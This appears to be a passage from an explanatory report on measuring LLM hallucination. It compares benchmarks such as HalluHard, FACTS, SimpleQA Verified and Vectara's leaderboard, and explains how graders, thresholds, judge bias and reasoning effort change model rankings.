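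To limit costs, the researchers used 100 of the opening questions in each of the three citation subjects and checked five claims per reply, for up to 1,500 claims per model and subject. In programming, they judged each reply as a whole and marked it as hallucinated if it installed, imported or called something that does not exist.

The table gives hallucination rates for three leading models of the time without web search.

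| Model | Legal cases | Research | Medical guidelines | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 84.1% | 85.9% | 31.7% | 61.9% |

GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate of the three models on law, research and medicine, but the highest on programming, slightly above Gemini's. The average doesn't show this change in order. It also mixes two units, since three of the columns count claims and the fourth counts replies.

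These rates are much higher than those on LongFact, an older test of long answers. Fan and colleagues note that models in OpenAI's GPT-5 family got down to about 1% on LongFact without web search, whereas GPT-5 in thinking mode had 65% on HalluHard. LongFact covers well-known subjects that many web pages describe, while HalluHard includes research papers with as few as five citations. HalluHard also has a stricter standard. A true claim fails if the cited source does not support it, so the 65% does not mean that 65% of the claims were false. On the research questions, Claude Opus 4.5 gave a faulty reference for 39% of its claims, but 84% of its claims failed the check on content. Much of what HalluHard counts is thus a real source cited for something it doesn't contain. That is serious for a lawyer or a doctor who relies on the citation, but it may matter less to someone who only wants the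 gist of a topic.

In the conversations, hallucination rates rose from turn to turn on the subjects with citations. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first reply reappeared later, and Fan and colleagues argue that models build on their own earlier mistakes in the conversation. In programming, the rate fell over the three turns. Those conversations tended to start with a broad request and narrow to fixing one function, which leaves less room for inventing things. A ranking based on first replies may therefore not hold for long conversations, and whether first replies understate or overstate the rate depends on the subject.

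### Things that do not exist

Testers can get a clean measure of invention by asking about something they made up. The only correct answer is that it doesn't exist, so graders don't need to look anything up. *HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani, updated August 2026) uses 204 questions to test whether a model fabricates evidence for a metric that appears nowhere in a long document. On average, GPT-5.5 avoided this 98.1% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 did so 81.4% of the time.

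As with the AA hallucination rate, a program that declined every question would get a perfect score, so the test also needs a matching set of questions whose answers are in the document.

Models may also hallucinate less about invented things than about obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues ran a separate experiment with 350 short questions. Some were about invented artworks and research papers, and others used the same wording to ask about real but little-known ones, such as works in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. Models abstained more often on the invented items and hallucinated more on the real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure real paper leaves a few traces in the training text, enough to make a guess more likely, while an invented title leaves none. If that is right, a model could score very well on questions about invented things and still make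 up the details of a real but obscure court case.

Tests like these are most useful to teams, such as customer service departments, whose users often get names wrong or ask about features that a product doesn't have.

### Tests that average several kinds of material

The FACTS Score, from Cheng and colleagues at Google, is the plain average of a model's accuracy on four tests. Parametric has 2,104 short recall questions. Search has 1,884 questions that usually take several steps to look up, and every model uses the same search engine. Multimodal has about 1,500 questions about images. Grounding requires long answers based only on a supplied document of up to 32,000 tokens, and a reply counts as accurate only if it properly addresses the request and the document supports all its claims.

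| Model | Grounding | Multimodal | Parametric | Search | FACTS Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 46.1% | 76.4% | 83.8% | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 46.9% | 63.2% | 63.9% | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 44.1% | 55.8% | 77.7% | 61.8 |
| o3 | 36.2% | 39.9% | 57.1% | 74.8% | 52.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 39.2% | 30.6% | 73.2% | 51.3 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first of 15 models on Grounding and thirteenth on Search. o3 and Claude 4.5 Opus, in the bottom two rows, are nearly tied overall, but o3 scored about 26 points higher on recalling facts and about 26 points lower on sticking to a document. Of the two, Claude is clearly the better choice for a law firm that works from its own files, and o3 is the better choice for someone who writes quiz questions without search. The average is useful only to someone who does all four tasks about equally often.

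Among newer models, the leader still depends on the test. According to a newsletter by Doroshenko, in March 2026 GPT-5.2 led Grounding with 76%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro led Search with 86% and Parametric with 79%.

Jiang, Lu and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong also averaged different tasks in *Beware AI's Tall Tales*, which tested 37 Chinese and American models in a Chinese-language setting. For factual hallucination, the models had to answer information questions, spot false facts and notice questions with contradictory premises. For what the researchers call faithful hallucination, the models had to follow instructions and stay consistent with the context. This second category includes leaving out something the user required and getting the format wrong, so it is wider than what this report calls faithfulness errors.

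HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* scores models out of 100 for factual control and faithful control, and its overall scores match a plain average of the two. GPT-5 in thinking mode came first overall with 86, after scoring 72 for factual control and 100 for faithful control. Claude 4 Opus in thinking mode scored one point higher for factual control, with 73, but its 92 for faithful control left it with 83 overall. OpenAI's o3 was in a five-way tie for fourteenth place on factual control, with 49, but ranked sixth overall because it scored 100 for faithful control.

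o3 scored a perfect 100 for faithfulness in the Hong Kong evaluation and 36% on Google's Grounding test, where only one of the 15 models did worse. The languages and tasks differed, and on Google's test a single unsupported claim is enough to fail a long reply. A gap this large is hard to guess from the word "faithful", so a buyer should look at a few test items before relying on a label like that.

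### Picking questions that models get wrong

Testers want questions that separate the best models, so they try out questions and throw away the easy ones. OpenAI built SimpleQA this way. The paper that introduced it, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), describes older sets such as TriviaQA and Natural Questions as saturated, meaning that good models got nearly everything right. GPT-4o and Claude both scored below 50% on SimpleQA.

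The choice of models used to filter the questions can affect the ranking. Suppose models A, B and C each know the answers to 600 of 1,000 candidate questions, and A and B both know 400 of the same answers. The tester removes the 400 questions that both A and B get right, leaving 600. A and B can each answer 200 of those, or 33%. If C can answer 300 of the removed questions, it can also answer 300 of the remaining ones, or 50%. All three models know the same number of answers, but C scores higher because the tester didn't use it as a filter.

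Cheng and colleagues were aware of the problem. They kept only recall questions that none of five open-weight models (models that anyone can download) could answer, and they chose open models because the leaderboard ranks commercial ones. They were less careful in the Search test, where they dropped all questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. Other models might still be able to answer some of the remaining questions without searching, but Gemini 2.5 Flash would not. It came last of the 15 models on Search, at 60%. The filter may partly explain that result, but it is unclear how much.

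### What cleaning up a test can do

Difficult questions are also more likely to have wrong or disputed answers in the answer key. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to 1,000. They removed questions that shared a source with another one, which left 3,095, and then near-duplicates, which left 2,664. SimpleQA had 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, so a model that knew a lot about Colombian towns could have gained up to 2.7 points from those alone.

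They also dropped 809 questions whose sources had restricted how AI companies may use their pages, and balanced the rest by subject and type of answer. They then removed 145 of the remaining 1,218 because the question was ambiguous or the sources disagreed. That is 12%, much more than the error rate of about 3% that SimpleQA's creators had estimated, although an ambiguous question doesn't always have a wrong answer in the key. They also added a range of acceptable answers for questions about numbers. Under the old key, a model that said Edinburgh Castle had 2,111,532 visitors in 2018 was marked wrong because the listed answer was 2,111,578.

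These corrections raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 54.0 to 58.4, although the model itself had not changed. Haas and colleagues then removed the 73 questions that all of their filter models got right, to leave room for future improvement, and Gemini's score fell to 55.6.

Some other models changed order. Haas and colleagues graded both versions with the same grader, and their figures imply that Claude Sonnet 4 had an F-score of 23.1 on the original questions, ahead of OpenAI's o4-mini with 20.5. On the cleaned set, o4-mini led with 23.4 to Sonnet's 18.7. Claude Opus 4 was nearly tied with DeepSeek R1 on the original questions but five points behind it on the cleaned set.

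When choosing among similar questions, Haas and colleagues at several steps preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. GPT-4o's score fell by 3.5 points from the original set to the cleaned one, and the scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's successors, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, fell by 4.0 and 4.4. No other falls were statistically significant. This pattern would be expected if the selection penalized the models used for it and their close relatives, although the new balance of subjects may have contributed. The cleaned set has better answer keys, but its ranking isn't necessarily fairer to those models.

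### Saturation and leakage

Even a well-made test becomes less useful for ranking models once they answer nearly every question correctly. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 in thinking mode scored 95.1% on SimpleQA with web search. If about 3% of the answer keys are wrong, a perfect model would score about 97%, only about two points higher, so the differences among the best models depend largely on the faulty questions. Haas and colleagues found that models with tools were also nearly perfect on their cleaned version of SimpleQA. Both versions could still separate the models of 2025 when they answered without search.

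Removing questions that every model gets right takes the same number of correct answers from each, so the order on accuracy stays the same and the gaps get wider. In the earlier example, a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 12 wrong and declines 28. Without 20 questions that every model got right, its accuracy falls from 60% to 50% and its wrong-answer rate rises from 12% to 15%. Its AA hallucination rate stays at 30%.

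Leakage is harder to see. Once questions and answers are on the web, they can end up in a model's training text, and the model can then answer correctly without knowing much about the subject. An old test is more likely to be in the training text of newer models, so leakage can look like progress. Vectara exposed its old documents to leakage by publishing them along with the summaries, but it keeps the new ones private. Google DeepMind (2025) released 3,513 examples from its tests and left the rest with Kaggle, the Google-owned data science platform that runs the evaluations.

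Outsiders can't check a private answer key for errors. Haas and colleagues could find the errors in SimpleQA only because OpenAI had published it.

Version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience has 3,000 questions, half as many as the original. Artificial Analysis says that it left out saturated questions, which nearly every model gets right, and this was one reason for the new version. But the average net score fell by only about two points. If all the remaining questions come from the old set, the removed half was on average only about four points easier than the half that was kept. Saturated questions would have scored close to 100, so they can have been only a small part of the removed half. Artificial Analysis must have removed most of the others for different reasons.

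Artificial Analysis looked for leakage by comparing each model's net score on the public questions with its score on the private ones. A model trained on the public questions should do better on them. Across 86 models, the average score was 0.2 points lower on the public questions, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.991, where 1 is perfect.

This is good evidence against widespread leakage, but it doesn't rule out leakage for individual models. If the scores of the 86 models had a standard deviation of 25 points, a correlation of 0.991 would still mean typical differences of about three points between a model's public and private results. One developer could have gained a few points from the public questions without visibly changing the correlation or the average. Checking a particular model would require its public and private scores and the number of questions behind each.

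## How the grader changes the result

Every score in the previous sections depends on a grader that decided which replies contained errors. The grader can be a person, a trained classifier or another language model, and different graders can give the same replies very different scores. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), Tamber, Bao and colleagues had three language models check 511 replies from OpenAI's o3-mini. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash found hallucinations in 29 of them (6%), o3-mini itself in 64 (13%), and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in 94 (18%).

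### Human annotators

Human annotators compare a reply with its source, or with an answer key, and mark the errors. Researchers usually treat the annotators' labels as the truth when they test automatic graders. But annotators are slow and expensive, and they often disagree with each other.

For *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), 11 annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, checked summaries by ten models of the time. Two or three annotators read each summary. When an annotator selected part of a summary, a browser tool highlighted the source sentences closest to it in meaning. The annotator then labelled each suspect part and wrote down the reason. The table explains the four labels with invented examples, for a source that says only that the lighthouse at Port Ellery changed from oil to electric light in 1931.

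| Label | Meaning | Example in a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted, intrinsic | contradicts the source | the change came in 1913 |
| Unwanted, extrinsic | not in the source, can't be inferred from it, and not true | the keeper's son designed the new lamp |
| Benign | not in the source, but true or reasonable, so a reader would accept it | Herbert Hoover was US president at the time |
| Questionable | people may disagree about whether it is a hallucination | the change was a major modernization |

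Each summary then received the worst label given to any of its parts, with unwanted as the worst, followed by questionable and benign. Summaries with no suspect parts counted as consistent.

The annotators first worked alone and then discussed their disagreements. Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In the first round, alpha was sometimes as low as 0. After the discussions, it was 0.75 for the consistent and unwanted labels, but only 0.58 when questionable summaries formed a third category. Even specialists therefore missed or disputed many hallucinations until a colleague pointed them out. A test that uses one annotator per reply doesn't have this check.

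Changing which labels count as errors can reorder the models. The table shows five of the ten models and their ranks among the ten on Vectara's leaderboard at the time.

| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted, questionable or benign | Order on Vectara's board |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39% | 66% | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44% | 62% | 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52% | 66% | 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49% | 84% | 6 |
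| Mistral-7B | 69% | 85% | 10 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a slightly lower rate of unwanted hallucinations than Gemini 1.5 Flash, but its rate was 18 percentage points higher when all three kinds of hallucination were counted. About a fifth of Claude's summaries had benign additions and nothing worse. Claude would therefore rank above Gemini only for users who welcome true background information that isn't in the document.

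All the rates are high because Bao and colleagues chose passages for which automatic detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. These rates therefore don't show how often the models hallucinated on ordinary documents.

### HHEM and its threshold

To build a trained classifier, developers collect documents and summaries, mark which summaries contain hallucinations, and train a model to predict the marks. The classifier can then check new summaries with little compute, but it usually gives a score without reasons.

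HHEM, the classifier behind Vectara's leaderboard, takes a document and a summary and gives a score from 0 to 1. A higher score means the document supports the summary better. Vectara counts any summary with a score below 0.5 as hallucinated.

The threshold hides how far each score is from it. A summary that scores 0.49 counts the same as one that scores 0.01, while one that scores 0.51 counts as sound. Suppose two models each write 100 summaries, with most scores above 0.7. Model A has four scores below 0.3, one between 0.3 and 0.5, and one between 0.5 and 0.7. Model B has one, two and six scores in those ranges.

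| Threshold | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 3% |
| 0.7 | 6% | 9% |

Model B has a lower hallucination rate than Model A at a threshold of 0.5 but a higher one at 0.7. Neither threshold is obviously right, since A has more summaries that HHEM scores as clearly bad and B has more that it scores as doubtful. Publishing the full distribution of scores, or the rates at several thresholds, would show whether the ranking depends on the threshold.

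The single verdict also doesn't show how many hallucinations a summary contains or how serious they are. A summary that invents a dose when describing a medical guideline counts the same as one that adds the name of the capital of France.

### How detectors did on hard cases

Bao and colleagues compared automatic detectors with their annotators' labels. They used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of hallucinated summaries that a detector flags and the share of sound summaries that it passes. Random guessing would score 50%. The open version of HHEM 2.1 scored 51%, the commercial version 56%, and the best detector, GPT-4 Turbo with a simple grading prompt, 58%.

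Part of this poor showing comes from how the passages were picked. When detectors disagree about a summary, at least one of them must be wrong, so a test made of such cases lowers the scores of the detectors that helped choose them, including the open version of HHEM. But the cases were also hard for detectors that did not help choose them, such as GPT-4 Turbo and a family of small detectors called MiniCheck, which scored between 50% and 55%.

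On three other sets of summaries with human labels, Tamber and colleagues found that the open version of HHEM scored between 64% and 77%. That is better than chance, but the grader still makes many errors for a test that ranks models whose hallucination rates differ by one or two points. Vectara's leaderboard now uses a newer commercial version, which may be more accurate.

A detector's accuracy also depends on how much text it checks at once. HHEM's balanced accuracy on FaithBench summaries rose from 53% to 67% when another model split the summaries into single claims and HHEM checked each one separately. On meeting summaries, the same procedure lowered it from 69% to 61%.

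### FaithJudge

The third kind of grader, often called a judge, is a general language model with written instructions. The tester gives it the source or answer key, the reply and a definition of each label, and asks it to choose a label. A judge can output an explanation with the label, and the tester can change the rules without training a new model. However, its labels can depend on the wording of the instructions, and developers may withdraw the model.

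FaithJudge, which Tamber and colleagues built mostly at Vectara, gives the judge an article and several summaries of it that people have already annotated. The annotations include the marked parts of each summary, the related passages in the article and the labels. The judge then decides whether a new summary is consistent with the article. The team tested this on FaithBench articles, which each have ten labeled summaries. They hid the labels of one summary, gave the judge the other nine as examples, and compared its verdict with the annotators'.

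In one case, an article called the chemical paraxylene "reportedly carcinogenic", but Grok 3's summary called it carcinogenic. The summary also changed "no reports" of casualties or toxic leaks to "no casualties or leaks". Tamber and colleagues show that FaithJudge flagged both changes. A strict reader would agree, though many people would not notice either one.

FaithJudge had a balanced accuracy of 84% with o3-mini as the judge. The same model without examples scored 63% or 69%, depending on the prompt, and the open version of HHEM scored 53%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to HHEM, which had helped select these difficult articles.

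The 84% covers only the summaries that annotators labeled consistent or unwanted. FaithJudge flagged 322 of the 396 unwanted summaries, missing 19% of the clear hallucinations, and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 consistent ones (13%). It also flagged 34 of the 84 benign summaries and 38 of the 67 questionable ones. If both of these groups count as hallucinated, its balanced accuracy falls to 78%.

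### The same models under HHEM and FaithJudge

GPT-3.5 Turbo had a hallucination rate of 1.9% on Vectara's board in August 2025 and 14.9% on FaithJudge's. Much of this gap probably comes from the test material. FaithJudge's board uses the hard FaithBench articles and an older collection called RAGTruth. RAGTruth adds more summaries, questions about supplied passages, and descriptions of businesses written from structured data. Tamber and colleagues also left out every RAGTruth source on which none of the original models had hallucinated.

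The models' order is easier to compare than their rates. Three models appear in both the FaithBench comparison and FaithJudge's board, although FaithJudge's board has a later version of GPT-4o. The first column gives each model's rank among the ten FaithBench models on the HHEM board in 2024.

| Model | Order under HHEM | FaithJudge rate, summaries only | FaithJudge rate, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
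| GPT-4o | 1 | 19.8% | 15.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2 | 20.3% | 14.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 23.0% | 28.4% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo overtakes GPT-4o on FaithJudge's overall rate, but on summaries alone the order is the same as under HHEM, so the swap comes from the extra tasks. Those tasks also account for most of Llama's high overall rate, because 77 of its 145 flagged replies were descriptions of businesses.

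Tamber and colleagues compared how the two graders and the human labels ordered all ten FaithBench models. Of the 45 possible pairs of models, FaithJudge reversed the annotators' order for six, and Vectara's HHEM board reversed it for 16. This favors FaithJudge, but the board's order came from a different and larger set of articles. In the 2024 figures from Bao and colleagues, the board at the time reversed only six pairs when all the labels counted. HHEM's worse result in 2025 may therefore have as much to do with changes in the board and the labeled articles as with the detector.

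FaithJudge's main practical limit is that it needs human labels for other summaries of the same article. It can check a new model on a fixed set of labeled articles, but a company that wants to use it on its own documents must first pay annotators to label summaries of them.

### How small grading errors reverse a ranking

Two figures describe the errors of a grader that gives yes-or-no verdicts. Its sensitivity is the share of hallucinated replies that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of sound replies that it flags by mistake. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* uses a standard formula that links them to the published rate:

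observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose a grader catches 90% of hallucinated replies and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones, and a model hallucinates in 2% of its replies. Out of 1,000 replies, the grader flags 18 of the 20 hallucinated ones and 49 of the 980 sound ones. The model's observed rate is therefore 6.7%, and nearly three quarters of the flags are false alarms. A second model with a true rate of 4% gets 36 correct flags and 48 false ones, for an observed rate of 8.4%. The second model hallucinates twice as often as the first, but its observed rate is only about a quarter higher.

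The ranking of the two models is still correct because the grader makes the same kinds of error on both. The ranking can reverse if the grader flags hallucinations that aren't there at a different rate for each model.

| Model | True rate | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2% | 90% | 5% | 6.7% |
| Second | 4% | 90% | 5% | 8.4% |
| First | 2% | 90% | 6% | 7.7% |
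| Second | 4% | 90% | 3% | 6.5% |

In the last two rows, the model that hallucinates half as often has the higher observed hallucination rate. This could happen if that model rephrases its sources more freely, so that the grader fails to match its sentences to the document, while the other model copies whole phrases.

When hallucinations are rare, nearly all replies are sound, so the grader's false alarms affect the ranking more than its misses do. If the grader's false-alarm rate stays at 5% on the first model's replies, the order reverses when its rate on the second model's replies falls below about 3.2%. Misses alone would reverse the order only if the grader's sensitivity dropped from 90% to below 48% on the second model's replies and stayed the same on the first's. Testers who want to rank models that rarely hallucinate should therefore check the flagged replies first.

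The same problem affects tests with an answer key. On AA-Omniscience, Gemini 4 Argon got about 48% of the questions right and 2% wrong. If the grader marked 1% of the model's right answers as wrong, those grading mistakes would account for about a quarter of the model's apparent errors.

### Correcting the observed rate

If the tester knows the grader's error rates, the formula can run backward:

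true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

For the first model above, that is (6.7% − 5%) / 0.85, which gives back 2%. Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after Rogan and Gladen's 1978 paper. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for scores from language-model judges. The tester has people label a sample of replies, called a calibration set, and counts how often the judge gets them wrong. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the same correction for failure rates and notes that it assumes the judge does better than random guessing.

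The correction works badly for a weak grader. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that it becomes unstable when the number it divides by is small. That number is about 0.68 for FaithJudge on the hard FaithBench cases, but only 0.05 for the open version of HHEM. With HHEM, an error of one point in the observed rate therefore becomes an error of about 19 points in the corrected rate.

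The calibration set also has to resemble the test. FaithJudge's false-alarm rate on FaithBench was 13%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's observed hallucination rate across all of FaithJudge's tasks was 7.6%, so correcting with the 13% figure would put Gemini's rate below zero. FaithJudge must raise far fewer false alarms on the other tasks. It flagged only one of Gemini's 139 answers to questions about supplied passages.

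Using one calibration set for all models would not fix a reversed ranking. In the example with unequal false-alarm rates, a tester who pooled both models might estimate a single false-alarm rate of 4.5%. The corrected rates would then be 3.7% for the first model and 2.3% for the second, still in the wrong order. Applying the same correction to every model changes the gaps between them but never their order. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that reusing a calibration set this way assumes the judge has the same error rates on every model.

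A safer method is to have people label a sample of each model's own replies. Suppose they check 500 of the first model's summaries and find hallucinations in 2%, while the judge flags 7% of those 500 and 6.7% of all the summaries. The sample was probably slightly worse than the rest, since the judge flagged more of it, so the tester lowers the human figure by the 0.3-point difference, to 1.7%. A refined version, PPI++, reduces random error by tuning how much of this correction is applied. Either version costs more because every new model needs its own human labels.

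### Whether judges favor their own family

A judge that is more lenient toward models from its own developer would wrongly flag fewer of their correct answers or miss more of their errors, and either would improve their scores. Studies have looked for this preference in several settings, with mixed results.

The strongest recent evidence that models favor their own answers comes from *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), in which eight models ranked their own and one another's answers to medical questions. All eight showed this bias. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did, and neither the answer's quality nor knowing which model wrote it explained the difference. This figure slightly overstates the bias because the other seven judges push that answer down when they move their own up. Compared with a neutral judge's ranking, the average shift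 would be about 1.07 positions.

Other tests found small effects or none. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma preferred feedback from its own family 3.8 points more often than other judges did, and Llama 2.6 points more often, but Qwen preferred its own family's feedback 2.8 points less often. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) used human scores to control for differences in quality between three model families and detected no favoritism toward any of them. For judges that also handle images, however, *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that every model tested favored its own output, and that models built on Qwen tended to favor one another.

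The main difficulty is separating bias from quality. If a judge gives its own family high scores, the family may simply have written better answers, a problem that *Who Judges Matters* (2026) examines in detail. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) avoided this problem by having ten models rate sets of story constraints that models had chosen from a shared list, so the sets carried no trace of a model's writing style. The judges showed no preference for their own sets when these were unlabeled, but they gave higher scores to sets labeled as their own and lower scores to sets labeled as another model's, whether or not the labels were true. Testers should therefore remove model names from replies before grading, although this doesn't remove a writing style familiar to the judge.

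Most of these studies asked for judgments of quality, which depend more on taste than fact-checking does. In the test at the start of this section, Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged 31 of its own replies and 29 of o3-mini's, whereas the other two judges flagged fewer of Gemini's. If Gemini favored itself, the effect was too small to rank it first.

Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* tests models on legal work and counts the material hallucinations in the documents they produce, meaning errors that would mislead a reader on a substantive point. One judge lists suspected hallucinations, and a second, the skeptic, checks each against the case file and can dismiss it. Artificial Analysis chose OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol as the skeptic after comparing several models. Among the 15 leading entries, OpenAI's models had 0.03 to 0.09 material hallucinations per task, while those from other developers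 had 0.36 to 1.68. This pattern deserves a check because the skeptic is also an OpenAI model.

OpenAI's models may really make that many fewer mistakes. GPT-6 Sol may also be more likely to accept text written in their style, or to miss their mistakes because it would make the same ones. The published rates can't distinguish these explanations, but having lawyers, or a strong model from another developer, check a sample of the same documents would help.

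### Artificial Analysis's changes of grader

Jackson and colleagues chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade AA-Omniscience because it agreed with human grading more closely than GPT-5 and two open models did, though they don't report how often it agreed. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also on their leaderboard, so it graded its own answers, but its measured hallucination rate was still high. A grader has less room for favoritism when comparing a short answer with a key than when ranking essays.

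Two capable graders could follow the grading prompt in the 2025 paper and still give the same answer different labels, because its rules can be read in different ways. Under the prompt, a number must be correct to the last significant figure of the reference answer. In one example, "100.2 million" is correct when the reference is 100 million. In another, "28.1 million" is only partially correct when the reference is 28 million, because it gives more detail than necessary. In a third, a height of 1.75 meters is acceptable when the reference is 1.73, although the example is meant to show only that a reply may leave out the unit.

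Artificial Analysis has since changed the grader twice. It switched to Gemini 3 Flash Preview in the first half of 2026, after Gemini 2.5 Flash was deprecated, and to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna in August. Luna now grades version 1.1 of the test. Artificial Analysis (2026) said it chose Luna for its strong agreement with human judgment.

According to the same announcement, most models moved by less than one point on the overall Intelligence Index, and the largest rise was 2.7 points, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. These changes are weak evidence of how the new grader affected AA-Omniscience scores, because the company replaced the graders of two other tests and updated a fourth test at the same time. AA-Omniscience's accuracy then made up 8% of the index and its hallucination rate 4%, so a grader that raised a model's AA hallucination rate by ten points without changing its accuracy would have lowered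 its index by only 0.4 points. A better check would be to label the same replies with both graders and report how much each of the four counts changed for every model.

The results from November 2025 and late 2026 therefore come from different graders as well as different models. Artificial Analysis attributes the drop of about two points in October to the new questions. That change is easier to interpret because Luna was already the grader before the questions were added.

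### Panels of judges

Using several judges can reduce both random mistakes and favoritism. Suppose three judges each have 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate, and their mistakes are independent. If the tester flags a reply only when at least two judges do, sensitivity rises to 97% and the false-alarm rate falls to 0.7%. The two models with true rates of 2% and 4% would then have measured rates of 2.7% and 4.6%, compared with 6.7% and 8.4% from a single judge.

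In practice, judges often make the same mistakes, because they are trained on similar text and the same sentences are hard for all of them to grade. If all three are wrong about the same replies, a majority vote is no more accurate than a single judge. Their agreement can also make the panel look more reliable than it is.

Adding weaker judges to a strong one can also make the grading less accurate. On FaithBench, Tamber and colleagues found that a vote among o3-mini and three weaker judges had a balanced accuracy of 80%, compared with 84% for o3-mini alone. In a second comparison, the three judges were closer in ability, and the vote beat o3-mini on three of four sets of replies. On RAGTruth summaries, the vote scored 88% and o3-mini scored 85%. The team still uses one judge on its leaderboard to save money.

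Panels differ in how they use their judges. FACTS Grounding, Google's test of answers from supplied documents, originally combined judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Artificial Analysis has a legal test with a rubric that lists what each document must contain, and it averages the rubric verdicts of GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5. The company reports minimal bias toward the judges' own families. In another test, AA-Briefcase, it assigns each rubric check to one of three judges, which grades that check for every model. This is cheaper than getting three verdicts per check, but no other judge's verdict can offset a mistake.

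Averaging the judges' scores reduces favoritism without removing it. If each judge in a panel of three gave its own model family three extra points, each of those families would keep one extra point after averaging, and a developer with no judge on the panel would get none. Google, Meta and Alibaba have no judge on the legal panel. The tester could leave out each judge's verdicts on its own family, but then different models would face different graders, and a strict judge's family would benefit from not being graded by that judge.

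## How model settings, tools and the tester affect the result

One model can get different scores even with the same questions and the same grader. On Vectara's old news stories, GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 4.9% at minimal reasoning effort and 1.4% at high effort, and dozens of other entries ranked between the two. Readers can't tell from a model's name how long it worked on each answer, whether it could search the web, what instructions it had or which version the tester used. For some products, they also can't tell from the name which model wrote the answer.

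### Reasoning effort

Developers offer effort levels such as medium, high, xhigh and max, and Artificial Analysis lists each level as a separate entry. The table shows AA-Omniscience results for two Anthropic models. Opus 5 answered the old questions and Fable 5.2 answered the new ones, so only rows for the same model can be compared.

| Model | Effort | Accuracy | Wrong-answer rate | Net score |
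|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | high | 77% | 13% | 64 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | xhigh | 78% | 13% | 65 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | max | 79% | 12% | 67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | xhigh | 60% | 25% | 35 |
| Claude Opus 5 | max | 61% | 24% | 37 |

Each step up added roughly one right answer per 100 questions and, if anything, slightly reduced the number of wrong ones. On an earlier Artificial Analysis board, GPT-6 Astra gained nothing, with a net score of 44 at high effort and 43 at xhigh. Differences this small could easily come from rounding and chance.

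Gemini 4 Carbon changed much more, with its AA hallucination rate rising from 4% at medium effort to 11% at high effort. Higher accuracy can raise that rate without any more wrong answers, but Carbon also gave more wrong answers at high effort, about 4.5% of all questions. At medium effort the figure was about 2% if Carbon got half the questions right, and it can't have been much above 4% even if Carbon got none right. Perhaps the extra work produced plausible but wrong answers to questions that Carbon would otherwise have declined.

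### Whether reasoning increases hallucination

The belief that reasoning makes models hallucinate more goes back to early 2025, when DeepSeek had just released R1, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* compared R1's summaries with those of V3, DeepSeek's ordinary chat model. HHEM flagged 14.3% of R1's summaries and 3.9% of V3's.

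Vectara then used pairs of language models to grade the same summaries, as well as summaries from OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and its non-reasoning model GPT-4o.

| Grader | R1 (reasoning) | V3 | o1 (reasoning) | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM 2.1 | 14.3% | 3.9% | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.4% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.1% | 2.0% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
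| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.9% | 2.7% | 1.4% | 1.9% |

R1 did worse than V3 under every grader, but its rate was nearly four times V3's under HHEM and only about one and a half times V3's under the language models. The order of o1 and GPT-4o depended on the grader. The reasoning model, o1, did worse than GPT-4o under HHEM but better under all three pairs of judges, by about five summaries in a thousand. Vectara concluded that it was too early to blame reasoning.

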